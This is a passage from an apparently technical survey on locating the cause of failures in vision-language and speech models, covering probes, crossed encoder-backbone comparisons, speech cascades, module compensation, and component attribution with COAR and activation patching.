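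The readout may also be given information that the system has to find for itself. For the matching tasks, Fu and colleagues gave the readout the exact locations of the marked points, while the system had to find the marks, read their labels and compare the points. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) measured how much this difference matters. In one task, Qwen3-VL-8B had to find a copy of a marked shape among four shapes in a second picture. A readout given the locations was right 100 percent of the time. A probe limited to the vector from which the backbone produces its answer was right 64 percent of the time, and the model's own answers were right 41 percent of the time.

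The perfect score is weak evidence about the model, because the matching shapes were identical pixel for pixel and were already easy to match at the encoder. The probe's lead over the written answers is more informative. It was still 21 points after Zhang corrected the answers for letter bias, so the backbone had computed something useful that did not appear in its output.

Semantic correspondence between photographs gave a different result. The written answers were 43.8 percent correct and the probe at the answer position was 43.3 percent correct, but a readout with access to the locations scored about 16 points higher. The visual tokens contained the match, but it never reached the position where the backbone produces its answer. Comparing only the encoder and the written answers would not have distinguished these two failures.

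The required answer format can also lower the score for a model's written answers. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, asked Qwen3-VL-4B to choose an object's location from nine options in 200 photographs. The model was right 68.5 percent of the time when the options were in English and 20.0 percent when the same options were given as pixel coordinates. This problem doesn't affect a probe, because its possible outputs are the answers themselves.

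### Checking what the probe has learned

A trained probe may learn to solve part of the task itself. For example, the depth readout of Fu and colleagues combines four layers of the encoder and learns from thousands of measured depths, so some of its 88.7 percent score may reflect processing that neither the encoder nor the adapter performs. A common control, which Chandhok and colleagues included, is to shuffle the labels in the probe's training data. If the probe still scores well, it is powerful enough to memorize arbitrary answers. This control does not rule out that a probe trained on correct labels learns a real but complicated rule.

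The blind baseline can serve as a second control. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another and compared probe scores with the model's answers on real and gray pictures. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Direction | Probe | Answers with picture | Answers with gray picture |
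|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9% | 82.4% | 49.4% |
| Above or below | 94.1% | 58.5% | 59.6% |
| In front or behind | 77.2% | 31.4% | 45.1% |

The probe did best on above and below, the one spatial relation for which removing the picture made no difference to the answers. Strengthening the corresponding direction inside the model raised accuracy there by about 20 points, but the gain was almost the same with a gray picture. For front and behind, the model did worse with the picture than without it, so it apparently used a real visual cue the wrong way round.

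Liao and colleagues explain the 94.1 percent as a built-in preference for "above". That can't be the whole explanation, because a fixed preference would not help a probe tell the two correct answers apart. The probe must have used something that varies between questions, such as the names of the objects or the picture. Running the same probe on gray pictures would help show which.

### Readable information that the output does not use

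Even information that comes from the picture may not affect the answer. In the shape-matching task, Zhang removed or amplified the part of the vector that the probe used. The model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so its output did not depend on that part. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports a similar result for three other backbones. Their middle layers contained answers that the models did not give, but copying those layers' vectors between runs did not reliably change the output.

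In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how common unused information is while allowing for an imperfect probe. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the color, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to search the visual tokens inside the backbone for evidence of both the object and the correct attribute. The probe found both in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

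The probe could have been wrong in some of these cases, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let μ be the true share of errors in which the evidence was present, m the share in which the probe found none, and r the probability that the probe finds none when there is none to find. Errors without evidence contribute r(1 − μ) to m, and evidence that the probe overlooks can only add to it, so

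m ≥ r(1 − μ), and therefore μ ≥ 1 − m/r

Nobody can measure r directly without knowing which vectors truly lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues added noise to the object in each picture and estimated r as the share of noisy pictures in which the probe found nothing. For LLaVA, m is 15.6 percent and the published bound is about 77.5 percent, which implies that this share was about 69 percent, since the bound is 1 − m/r. The bound for Qwen is 61.0 percent.

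The calculation assumes that the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is truly missing as when the object is noisy, which may not always be true. If an encoder registers a fire truck but not its color, the probe might still predict red because fire trucks are usually red. Noise hides the truck as well as its color, removing this cue, which would make the bound too high.

When the researchers increased the backbone's attention to the object, they corrected 25.2 percent of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12 percent of the others. This difference gives some independent support for the view that the probe was detecting something relevant, although about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained.

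### Why a rearranged space can keep the answer

Fu and colleagues found no significant loss at the adapter, while Li and colleagues found that LLaVA's adapter changed more than half of an image's nearest neighbors. The two tests have different standards. Fu and colleagues' test requires only that the correct option be more similar to a reference point than the other three options are. If the adapter lowers the correct option's similarity from 0.9 to 0.5 and the others' from at most 0.6 to at most 0.4, the correct option still ranks first. Li and colleagues compared lists of nearest neighbors drawn from a large collection, and such a list can change whenever two images with almost equal similarity swap ranks.

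A trained probe can also undo much of the adapter's stretching, but the probes of Chandhok and colleagues still lost about 5 points on bird species at LLaVA-1.5's adapter, consistent with the loss Li and colleagues measured with birds. The adapter probably loses some fine detail, or at least makes it harder to read, but the tasks Fu and colleagues chose seldom depend on such detail.

### Whether the best module to tune is the one at fault

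The fine-tuning experiment by Fu and colleagues shows how the failure can be repaired, but it is weaker evidence of where the information was lost. This is because the language model comes last and, like the reranker in the captioning system, can learn to compensate for earlier faults.

Equal numbers of trainable parameters also don't make the modules equally able to learn the tasks. The adapter in these systems processes each patch separately and has no access to the question, so tuning can't make it compare two marked points. The language model can combine all the patches with the text at every layer, so it would have an advantage on the matching tasks even if the original fault lay elsewhere.

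A successful repair may reveal little about what caused the failure. Zhang trained 32 attention heads, small units that move information between positions, that experiments had singled out as important for comparing pictures in Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy on semantic correspondence rose from 43.0 to 71.2 percent, but training the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7 percent. Without this comparison, the first result would have looked like much stronger evidence that the selected heads were at fault.

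Tuning can also fail to close the gap. Tartaglini and colleagues trained their three systems on 100,000 chart questions, and accuracy rose from 54–67 percent to 78–86 percent. They see the remaining gap as a sign of limits in the architecture, although other training methods might do better.

### Results on newer models

Some of the original failures have shrunk in studies published in 2026, which repeat these comparisons mostly on models from 2025. Fu and colleagues took their matching tasks from the BLINK benchmark, and their four systems scored 17.0 to 28.7 percent on low-level matching. In Zhang's tests, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 66.9 percent on the same low-level matching task without extra training, but only 36.7 percent on semantic correspondence. Joining pretrained modules therefore does not always leave low-level matching near chance.

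Large gaps remain between what the encoder captures and what the model reports when a task requires every detail of a picture. *Grid2Matrix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write out the colors in a picture of a grid as a table of numbers. With three colors, guessing gets about 33 percent of the squares right. Qwen3-VL-8B got 35 percent right on a 12 by 12 grid, while a probe on its encoder recovered a 32 by 32 grid perfectly.

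Part of this gap probably comes from having to write out the grid. The probe predicts all the squares at once, but the model has to produce 144 numbers in order, and its accuracy generally fell toward the right and the bottom of the grid, possibly because it lost track of position. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, copied 97.3 percent of 9 by 9 grids without a mistake, while Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B copied none correctly.

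Zhang and colleagues also found that joint training improved the encoder. On the 32 by 32 grid, a probe scored 75.4 percent with the original SigLIP 2 encoder and 100 percent with the version inside Qwen3-VL-8B. An auditor who tested only the published original would have blamed the encoder for losses that no longer occur in the finished system.

Larger modules had mixed effects. Qwen3-VL-32B uses the same type of encoder as the 8-billion-parameter version but a larger backbone, and it got 62.4 percent of the squares right on the 12 by 12 grid. InternVL3.5-38B has a much larger encoder than the 14-billion-parameter version, and a probe recovered more information from that encoder on the densest grids. Yet the model's written accuracy on the 12 by 12 grid was 39.6 percent, compared with 46.2 percent for the smaller model.

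## What does replacing or removing one module show?

InternVL3.5-38B has both a larger encoder and a larger backbone than the 14-billion-parameter version, so comparing their scores cannot show which module makes the difference. Researchers can separate the effects of the two modules with a crossed design, in which they pair each of several encoders with each of several backbones, train all the systems the same way, and compare the results.

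### A two-by-two example

Suppose a team has two encoders, P and Q, and two backbones, 1 and 2. It builds all four encoder-backbone pairs and tests each on 100 questions. The numbers are invented.

| | Backbone 1 | Backbone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder P | 50 correct | 60 correct |
| Encoder Q | 58 correct | 62 correct |

Replacing encoder P with Q adds 8 points with backbone 1 and 2 points with backbone 2, an average of 5. Replacing backbone 1 with backbone 2 adds 10 points with P and 4 with Q, an average of 7. The interaction is 62 − 58 − 60 + 50 = −6.

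A negative interaction means the two improvements overlap. For example, encoder Q may make a blurred chart label legible, while backbone 2 can infer the same label from the rest of the chart. Either improvement alone is enough to answer the question correctly, so the second adds nothing. A team that had built only the weakest and the strongest system would have seen a gain of 12 points but could not have divided it between the encoder and the backbone.

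With more encoders and backbones, the score of each pair can be written as

score(e, b) = m + α(e) + β(b) + γ(e, b) + noise

The term m is the average score over all systems, α(e) is how far systems with encoder e are above or below that average, and β(b) is the same for backbone b. The interaction γ(e, b) is the effect specific to that pair, and the noise is the variation between training runs. If the team trains each pair only once, it cannot tell γ from noise. Noise also affects estimates of interactions more than estimates of average effects. In the two-by-two design, if retraining the same system changes its score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated average effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and the estimated interaction has one of 2 points.

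### What large grids have found

In *Mordal*, He, Jang and Chowdhury (2025) trained all 49 combinations of seven encoders and seven backbones on the same data. This took 5,439 hours of computing on graphics cards, or about 111 hours per system. The table gives results for four of the systems on GQA (questions about everyday photographs) and AI2D (questions about science diagrams).

| System | GQA | AI2D |
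|---|---|---|
| CLIP and Vicuna 7B | 61.5% | 54.8% |
| SigLIP and Vicuna 7B | 66.4% | 53.0% |
| CLIP and Llama 3 8B | 55.8% | 58.2% |
| SigLIP and Llama 3 8B | 56.4% | 60.1% |

Replacing the CLIP encoder with SigLIP raises the GQA score by 4.9 points when the backbone is Vicuna, but by only 0.6 when it is Llama 3. On AI2D, the same change lowers the score by 1.8 points with Vicuna and raises it by 1.9 with Llama 3. With either encoder, Llama 3, the newer backbone, scores lower than Vicuna on GQA's photographs and higher on AI2D's diagrams. The choice of backbone seems to matter most on AI2D, where the four best of the 49 systems all used Qwen2, each with a different encoder.

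Differences of 2 or 3 points may not mean much here, because on another test, ScienceQA, He and colleagues report a score of 70.4 percent for CLIP with Vicuna in one table and 67.6 percent in another.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built the largest grid so far in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They combined 70 encoders with three small backbones of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and averaged each of the 210 systems' scores on 11 tests. Each backbone had a different best encoder, but this is only limited evidence of interaction because the leading encoders scored so closely. The four best systems with Qwen2.5 were within 0.8 points of one another, and the team trained only one system per pair.

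Encoders that learned from images with text took the top places with all three backbones. *LLaVA-MORE* (2025) also reports that such encoders beat DINOv2, which learned from images alone, with both a small and a medium-sized backbone.

### Better language models and better encoders

Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, asked whether the two modules affect different abilities. They built variants of LLaVA-1.5 and gave them fine-grained and general tests. In the fine-grained tests, the model has to pick the exact category of an object, such as a species of flower, a breed of pet or a dish, from five options. The researchers used a separate image-text model to select the most tempting wrong options. The general score is the average of three broad multiple-choice benchmarks.

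| System | Fine-grained | General |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and Vicuna 7B | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| DFN-CLIP and Vicuna 7B | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| CLIP and Qwen2 7B | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| DFN-CLIP and Qwen2 7B | 68.0% | 49.5% |

Across all the trained variants, replacing Vicuna with Qwen2 added an average of 7.5 points on the fine-grained tests and 7.4 on the general ones. As long as the adapter had first trained on captions, replacing CLIP with DFN-CLIP, a stronger encoder, added 4.5 points on the fine-grained tests but only 1.2 on the general ones. The better language model therefore raised both scores about equally, while the better encoder mainly helped with fine distinctions. The interactions in the table are small, at 1.7 and 1.0 points.

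A better language model backbone helps a system name flowers. All the systems gave their answers in the required format, so Ghosh and colleagues think the better backbones knew more about the options.

The result for encoders depends on what the new encoder is better at. DFN-CLIP is especially good at recognizing objects, including those in ImageNet, one of the four fine-grained tests. An encoder that was better at reading small print might have raised other scores. DFN-CLIP is also larger than CLIP and takes bigger pictures, so the backbone gets 729 visual tokens instead of 576. Size alone probably does not explain the gain, though. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) reports that moving from the base to the large version of DINOv2 raised the accuracy of fine-grained classification based on the encoder's vectors by only 0.6 percent, and the giant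 version added another 0.3.

*What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024) concludes that, for modules of a fixed size, the quality of the language model affects the finished system more than the quality of the encoder. That study used a cross-attention architecture and measured general benchmarks. *African or European Swallow?* (2024) studied the recognition of fine-grained object categories and found large gains from a better encoder, SigLIP, and consistent gains from larger language models.

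Training can matter as much as the choice of modules. When Ghosh and colleagues trained the backbone along with the adapter during the caption stage, the fine-grained score rose by 5.5 points, more than the average gain from DFN-CLIP. Their best system reached 73.4 percent, while Qwen2-VL-7B, which also combines DFN-CLIP with Qwen2, scored 87.9 percent. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of this gap to Qwen2-VL's far larger training set of 1.4 trillion tokens.

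### Why an encoder swap changes more than the encoder

Adding combinations to a crossed design cannot isolate the encoder's effect, because each new encoder still comes with a new adapter, and in most studies joint training then changes the backbone too. *Perception Encoder* (2025) makes a typical comparison. It pairs each candidate encoder with a new adapter, then trains the system in two stages like LLaVA's. Systems that started with the same backbone, Llama 3.1 8B, therefore ended with different versions of it.

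The measured effect of an encoder is therefore the effect of starting with that encoder and following a particular training recipe. When Ghosh and colleagues skipped the caption stage, so that joint training began with an untrained adapter, the same switch to DFN-CLIP lowered the general score by 2.5 points on average instead of raising it by 1.2.

In a more extreme case from their grid, Yang and colleagues tested the large version of SigLIP 2 with pictures of two sizes.

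| Picture size | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen3 1.7B | SmolLM2 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 384 pixels | 53.0 | 52.6 | 45.9 |
| 512 pixels | 54.5 | 39.2 | 35.8 |

Larger pictures raise the score by 1.5 points with Qwen2.5 but lower it by 13.4 with Qwen3 and 10.0 with SmolLM2. With Qwen3, the score for reading text in photographs falls from 45.2 to 12.1. By the formula above, this is a very large interaction, but Qwen3 can probably use encoders at this resolution, because it scored 52.5 with another version of SigLIP 2 at 512 pixels. A failed training run seems a better explanation. Training the pair again from a different random start would test this.

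How well each adapter happened to train can't explain the whole ranking, however. Yang and colleagues also developed a score, RAVEL, that they compute before training any adapter. For each captioned image in a set, they find the 100 most similar images according to the encoder and the 100 most similar captions according to the language model, then measure how much the two lists overlap. Within each backbone, the encoders' ranking by this overlap had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.90 with their ranking by final score, where 1 would mean an identical order. The original modules therefore largely determined which systems did well. But the 70 encoders differed enormously in quality, so we can infer little from the correlation about the order of top encoders with similar scores.

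Krojer and colleagues kept the backbone frozen in their nine systems, which removed one of the three changes. The adapter can also be removed from the comparison, but only if the modules exchange words, which is possible with speech.

### A speech model and a transcriber with the same backbone

The older alternative to a speech model with an encoder and an adapter is a cascade, in which a speech recognizer produces a transcript and an ordinary language model processes it. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared the two approaches in a matched-backbone comparison, which keeps the underlying language model the same. For each of three open-weight speech models, Billa built a cascade from the speech recognizer Whisper and the language model reported as the speech model's backbone: Llama 3.1 8B for Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal. A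 fourth speech model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, has no published backbone to match.

Billa's hypothesis concerns tasks for which the transcript is enough. On such tasks, a speech model and its matched cascade should give the same answer to each question, including the same wrong answers. To define these tasks, Billa uses the difference

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

A is the recording, T is its transcript and Y is the correct answer. As in the previous section, I measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The recognizer makes the transcript from the recording, so ΔI cannot be negative. It should be close to zero for the topic of a news story and larger for sarcasm, which often depends on tone of voice.

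The hypothesis does not follow from the formula. If ΔI is zero, the sound adds nothing about the correct answer, but two systems could still use the words differently and make different mistakes. Billa therefore had to test agreement question by question. The measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which the systems agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each system gives each answer. If each system chooses each of four topics equally often, c is 0.25. If they agree on 95 of 100 questions, κ is (0.95 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.93.

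Ultravox and its matched cascade reached 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on commonsense questions and 0.75 on whether a film review was positive. Two cascades that shared a language model but used a large and a small version of Whisper reached 0.93 to 0.98. On news topics, Ultravox was about as close to its cascade as those two cascades were to each other. It was less close on the other two tasks.

On the commonsense questions, κ was 0.65 when Billa compared Ultravox with a cascade built on Qwen2.5-7B. This was 0.13 lower than with the matched backbone, a gap that came from the difference in language models. For clips of sarcastic and sincere speech, matching the backbone raised κ from 0.25 to 0.55. Anyone who had compared Ultravox only with the Qwen cascade might have mistaken these differences for an effect of processing the audio directly.

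### Shared wrong answers

Two good systems can have a high κ because both are usually right, so shared mistakes are more informative. If each system is right on 85 percent of questions with four possible answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 73 percent, which gives a κ of 0.64.

When Ultravox and its matched cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. Of these joint errors, 81 percent followed a correct transcription, so Billa attributes them to the language model. The two systems also gave the same wrong answer in 85 percent of joint errors on the commonsense questions and 68 percent on recognizing emotions. This measure does not apply to film reviews, which have only one possible wrong answer. Of the joint errors on reviews, 66 percent involved a faulty transcript, which can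 reverse a review's meaning by omitting a single "not".

Some of the overlap probably comes from ambiguous questions. Both systems labeled a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft as business, while the dataset counts it as science and technology. Many other language models might also choose business. But Billa found more overlap between systems with matched backbones than between systems with different ones, which ambiguous questions alone would not explain. This is good evidence that most of Ultravox's mistakes about news topics originate in the backbone.

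Qwen2-Audio behaved differently. Its agreement with the matched cascade (κ) ranged from 0.54 to 0.85 on the three text-based tasks. For film reviews, matching the backbone lowered κ from 0.62 to 0.54. Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio processes sentiment in a distinct way.

The audio processing may not explain this. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2-Audio answers typed questions 2.2 points worse than the language model it started from, so audio training probably changed its backbone. The cascade may also have the wrong backbone, since Billa reports measurements from Qwen2-Audio's layer 31 but Qwen2-7B has only 28 layers. In either case, the two systems would have different language models, and comparing them could not isolate the effect of the audio processing. Whatever Qwen2-Audio did differently did not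 help with sarcasm, where it chose correctly between two answers 52.8 percent of the time.

### Erasing the words inside a speech model

Billa also tested whether speech models need an internal version of the transcript, using a method called LEACE. It removes a chosen kind of information from a network's vectors so that a linear probe can no longer detect it, while changing the vectors as little as possible. Billa applied it at nine layers at once. The table gives Ultravox's accuracy after different removals, with the number of directions removed in brackets.

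| Information removed | News topics | Film reviews | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 86.1% | 40.8% |
| Text (159) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random directions (159) | 78.9% | 84.6% | 18.9% |
| Pitch and loudness (2) | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.7% |

Removing the text directions also reduced Qwen2-Audio's scores to zero on every task. Billa takes this as proof that the models' predictions depend causally on internal text.

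The zeros are too low for that conclusion. A model that had lost the words of a film review but could still answer would guess right about half the time. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer produced valid answers. Billa kept the erasure active while the model wrote its answer, and the same directions may be necessary for writing any words. Repeating the erasure with typed questions would help separate the loss of the review's words from the loss of the ability to write an answer.

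In a gentler experiment, Billa used the logit lens to turn the vectors in Ultravox's layer 31 into words, then gave those words to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B as if they were a transcript. Only about a third of the words appeared in the true transcript. On news topics, where a few keywords such as "football" are enough, the copy still agreed with Ultravox (κ = 0.94) slightly more than the Whisper cascade did. On the sentiment of film reviews, κ was only 0.14, and the copy was right 51.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.2 percent for Ultravox. The decoded words therefore accounted for Ultravox's answers about topics but not about sentiment.

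For emotions, the erasure suggests that Ultravox makes little use of how people sound. Probes could still predict loudness well and pitch to some extent in the last layer, but removing both lowered the emotion score by only 3.1 points. Billa concludes that speech models keep acoustic information without using it. This result calls for caution because the random removal lowered the score on the same task by 21.9 points. Emotion scores appear to be sensitive to almost any large disturbance.

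### When noise reverses the comparison

All the agreement figures above come from clean recordings. Billa also added background noise of several people talking, up to the same loudness as the speaker. At that level, the cascade with large Whisper and Qwen2.5 lost 0.5 to 4.2 points on the three text-based tasks. The speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on film reviews and commonsense questions.

Gemini was 2.0 points ahead of this cascade on clean film reviews but 5.6 points behind it when background voices were added. The voices did not change either system's language model, so Gemini's extra loss most likely came from how it processes audio. Billa attributes the cascade's stability to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied recordings. A speech model and a cascade can therefore seem interchangeable on clean audio only because the recordings are easy for both front ends to process.

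### Why models understand speech less well than text

A speech model often answers a spoken question worse than the language model it was built from answers the same question in writing. Cuervo and colleagues call this difference the text-speech understanding gap and identify two causes. One is forgetting, the loss of text ability during speech training. The other is cross-modal misalignment, in which the trained model responds differently to the same content in speech and in text.

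The accuracy gap can be split in the same way. If B is the original language model and S is the speech model built from it, then

B(text) − S(speech) = [B(text) − S(text)] + [S(text) − S(speech)]

The first bracket is the ability lost on text, and the second is the further loss when the question is spoken. The table shows this breakdown, in percentage points, for Cuervo and colleagues' average scores on six tests of knowledge and reasoning. Small discrepancies come from rounding.

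| System | Total gap | Lost on text | Lost from text to speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B (cascade) | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 17.8 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| GLM-4-Voice-9B | 20.1 | 13.6 | 6.5 |
| DiVA (Llama 3.1 8B) | 26.1 | 3.0 | 23.1 |

GLM-4-Voice and Qwen2-Audio have similar total gaps for different reasons. About two thirds of GLM-4-Voice's gap is already present with typed questions, which points to changes in its backbone. Almost all of Qwen2-Audio's gap appears only with speech. That part could come from the encoder, the adapter or the backbone's handling of their output, and these scores cannot separate them.

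To study the causes under controlled conditions, Cuervo and colleagues trained many speech versions of Qwen2.5-3B with the same frozen encoder and the same adapter design. They varied the training objective, the data and the length of training. They then measured both causes from the models' predictions of the next word:

forgetting = average of D( B(next word | text) ‖ S(next word | text) )

misalignment = average of D( S(next word | text) ‖ S(next word | speech) )

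D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. In the versions trained on ordinary speech recordings, misalignment alone explained 75 percent of the variation in performance on spoken questions. Forgetting alone explained about 46 percent, but after accounting for misalignment, it explained only 5 percent of the remaining variation.

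The usual objective, which trains a model to predict the actual next word, made misalignment worse as training continued. Cuervo and colleagues had more success with distillation, which trains the speech model to reproduce the original model's probabilities for the same content in writing. They estimated that with distillation alone, misalignment would level off at 0.13 on ordinary recordings and 0.04 on synthetic speech covering a wider range of subjects. Their final 3-billion-parameter model, which combined distillation with a small amount of synthetic speech on its weakest subjects, had a gap of 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 for a cascade with the same language model.

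These versions all started from the same three modules, so the differences between them came from training. A speech model can therefore have a large gap even if none of its original modules caused it, and replacing the encoder may be the wrong fix.

### When one module does another's work

When a researcher removes a module's function, the remaining modules may make up for the loss. This can happen even though removal seems more direct than replacement, since the rest of the system can stay as it was. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, tested this in LLaVA-1.5 and similar models that use a CLIP encoder. Their task was identifying parts of animals and people, which depends on context because a patch of brown fur, for example, is hard to recognize as an ear without the rest of the cat.

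The researchers used 567 photographs with 2,840 marked parts. They disabled attention between the patches showing a part and the rest of the picture, first in the encoder, then in the backbone, then in both. The patches of a part could still exchange information with one another. The researchers then applied the logit lens to these patches inside the backbone and noted how high the correct word, such as "ear", ranked in the vocabulary:

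score = 1 − log(rank) / log(vocabulary size)

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, first place scores 1, tenth place 0.75 and hundredth place 0.5. The best patch determines each part's score.

The intact models averaged about 0.8 or more. Disabling attention in the backbone lowered the score only slightly, since the encoder had already supplied most of the context. Disabling it in both modules lowered the score sharply. When the researchers disabled it only in the encoder, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA recovered most of that loss, and the 7-billion-parameter models recovered less.

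The backbone's ability to make up for missing context also depended on which of the encoder's 24 layers lacked it. The larger LLaVA did almost as well as before when the researchers removed context from the last six layers, but removing it from the last 18 hurt performance about as much as removing it from all 24. Takishita and colleagues infer that the first six layers extract basic visual features that the backbone cannot rebuild. When more encoder layers lacked context, the correct words emerged later in the backbone, as would be expected if it needed extra layers to collect the missing context.

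Such compensation makes removal tests understate a module's role, because they measure only the part of its contribution that the other modules cannot replace. Suppose a system scores 80 when intact, 74 without context in the encoder, 78 without it in the backbone and 45 without it in both. The separate losses are 6 and 2 points, but the joint loss is 35. A researcher who tested one module at a time would conclude that context hardly matters. In the intact system, the encoder may provide nearly all of the benefit from context, yet removing context from the encoder lowers the score by only 6 points because the backbone compensates.

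Training gives the other modules even more opportunity to compensate. Takishita and colleagues changed finished models without retraining them, but most encoder comparisons retrain the backbone with each new encoder. If the backbone learns to compensate for a weak encoder, the difference between encoders will look smaller than it was before training.

The experiment may exaggerate how much of the encoder's work a backbone can do, though. The encoder still processed the rest of the picture normally, so the patches around a missing ear could already indicate that they belonged to a cat. The backbone would then only have had to connect that information with the ear. The score also measures only whether the right word is readable inside the backbone, not whether it reaches the written answer.

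## Can the cause be traced to particular layers, heads or weights?

Replacing a module shows the effect of the module as a whole, but each module contains thousands of smaller parts, such as the filters of an image classifier or the attention heads of a language model. If researchers could measure how much each part contributes to an answer, they might find the cause of a failure without first deciding which module to suspect.

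Component attribution gives each part a score that estimates how ablating that part would change the output. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) defined this task and proposed a method for it called COAR (component attribution via regression).

### How COAR scores the parts

For image classifiers, Shah and colleagues summarized the output as a margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. The margin is positive when the network classifies the image correctly.

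The researcher takes one image, sets the weights of a random set of parts to zero, runs the network and records the margin. After thousands of runs with different random sets, the researcher fits the linear equation that best predicts the margin from the list of working parts:

margin ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

Here x_i is 1 if part i is working and 0 if it is ablated. The fit chooses the constant b and the scores w to minimize the sum, over all runs, of

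(predicted margin − measured margin)²

A positive score means that the part supports the correct answer for this image. A negative score means that ablating the part should help.

Suppose a network has only three parts, A, B and C, so a researcher can test all eight combinations. A and B do the same job, and either can do it alone.

| Parts ablated | Measured margin | Predicted by COAR | Predicted from single ablations |
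|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| A and C | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B and C | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| All three | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Ablating A or B alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests one part at a time gives both a score of 0 and gives C a score of 2. Predictions from these scores are exact unless A and B are both ablated, when they are off by 4. COAR gives all three parts a score of 2, with b = 0. Its predictions are off by 1 in every row, because a linear equation has no term for two parts that can replace each other. COAR splits the joint contribution of A and B equally, as the Shapley value did for the encoder and the language model, and the equal split is again a convention.

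### Testing the scores on new ablations

Real networks have far too many combinations to test them all, so Shah and colleagues relied on random samples.

| Network | Parts scored | Share ablated per run | Random ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision transformer, trained on ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

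They then ablated new random sets of parts and compared the measured margins with the predicted ones. For the ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for the best of four rival methods, which ablated one part at a time. For the ResNet-18, the correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when they ablated 15 percent of the parts instead of the 10 percent used for fitting.

COAR clearly outperformed the other methods tested, but a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation in the margin unexplained. The test also measured the combined effect of about 1,100 filters at a time, so it doesn't confirm the score of any particular filter.

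### Changing a network's behavior with the scores

Shah and colleagues also used the scores to edit networks. They compared each part's scores on the images whose predictions they wanted to fix with its scores on reference images, then ablated the parts that most harmed predictions on the first group relative to the second.

A ResNet-50 mistook a ballpoint pen for a keyboard, and ablating three of its 22,720 filters corrected the error. The researchers could fix each misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set separately this way, with a median loss in overall accuracy of at most 0.2 percent.

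In another experiment, they planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a network's predictions, by adding a blue square to half of the airplane pictures in a ResNet-18's training data. Adding the square to test pictures then lowered accuracy from 89 to 37 percent. Using ten pairs of pictures with and without the square, they identified 25 filters to ablate, about 1 percent of the total. Ablating them raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84 percent and changed accuracy on clean pictures by no more than 1 percent.

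The third experiment used CLIP to classify household objects. Misleading text in a picture, such as the word "taxi", lowered its accuracy from 95 percent to 51 percent when the researchers added the text digitally and to 54 percent when the text was physically present. Ablating 300 parts, or 0.4 percent, raised these figures to 89 and 86 percent. The researchers had chosen the parts using only 15 pairs of pictures with digital text, so the repair also worked on physical text, which they had not used to choose the parts.

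These edits show that changing a small set of parts is enough to change a behavior, but not that the behavior is stored only there, since changing a different set might work as well. In the backdoor experiment, the researchers could make matching pairs because they knew the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't know. Shah and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether locating a behavior helps in editing it.

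### Copying vectors between runs

Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another and, unlike COAR, leaves the weights unchanged. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on both and stores its internal vectors, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one vector replaced by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that vector carried information that distinguishes the two cities.

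*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes the same procedure for a vision-language model and measures the share of the original preference that the copied vector restores. A common way to write this is

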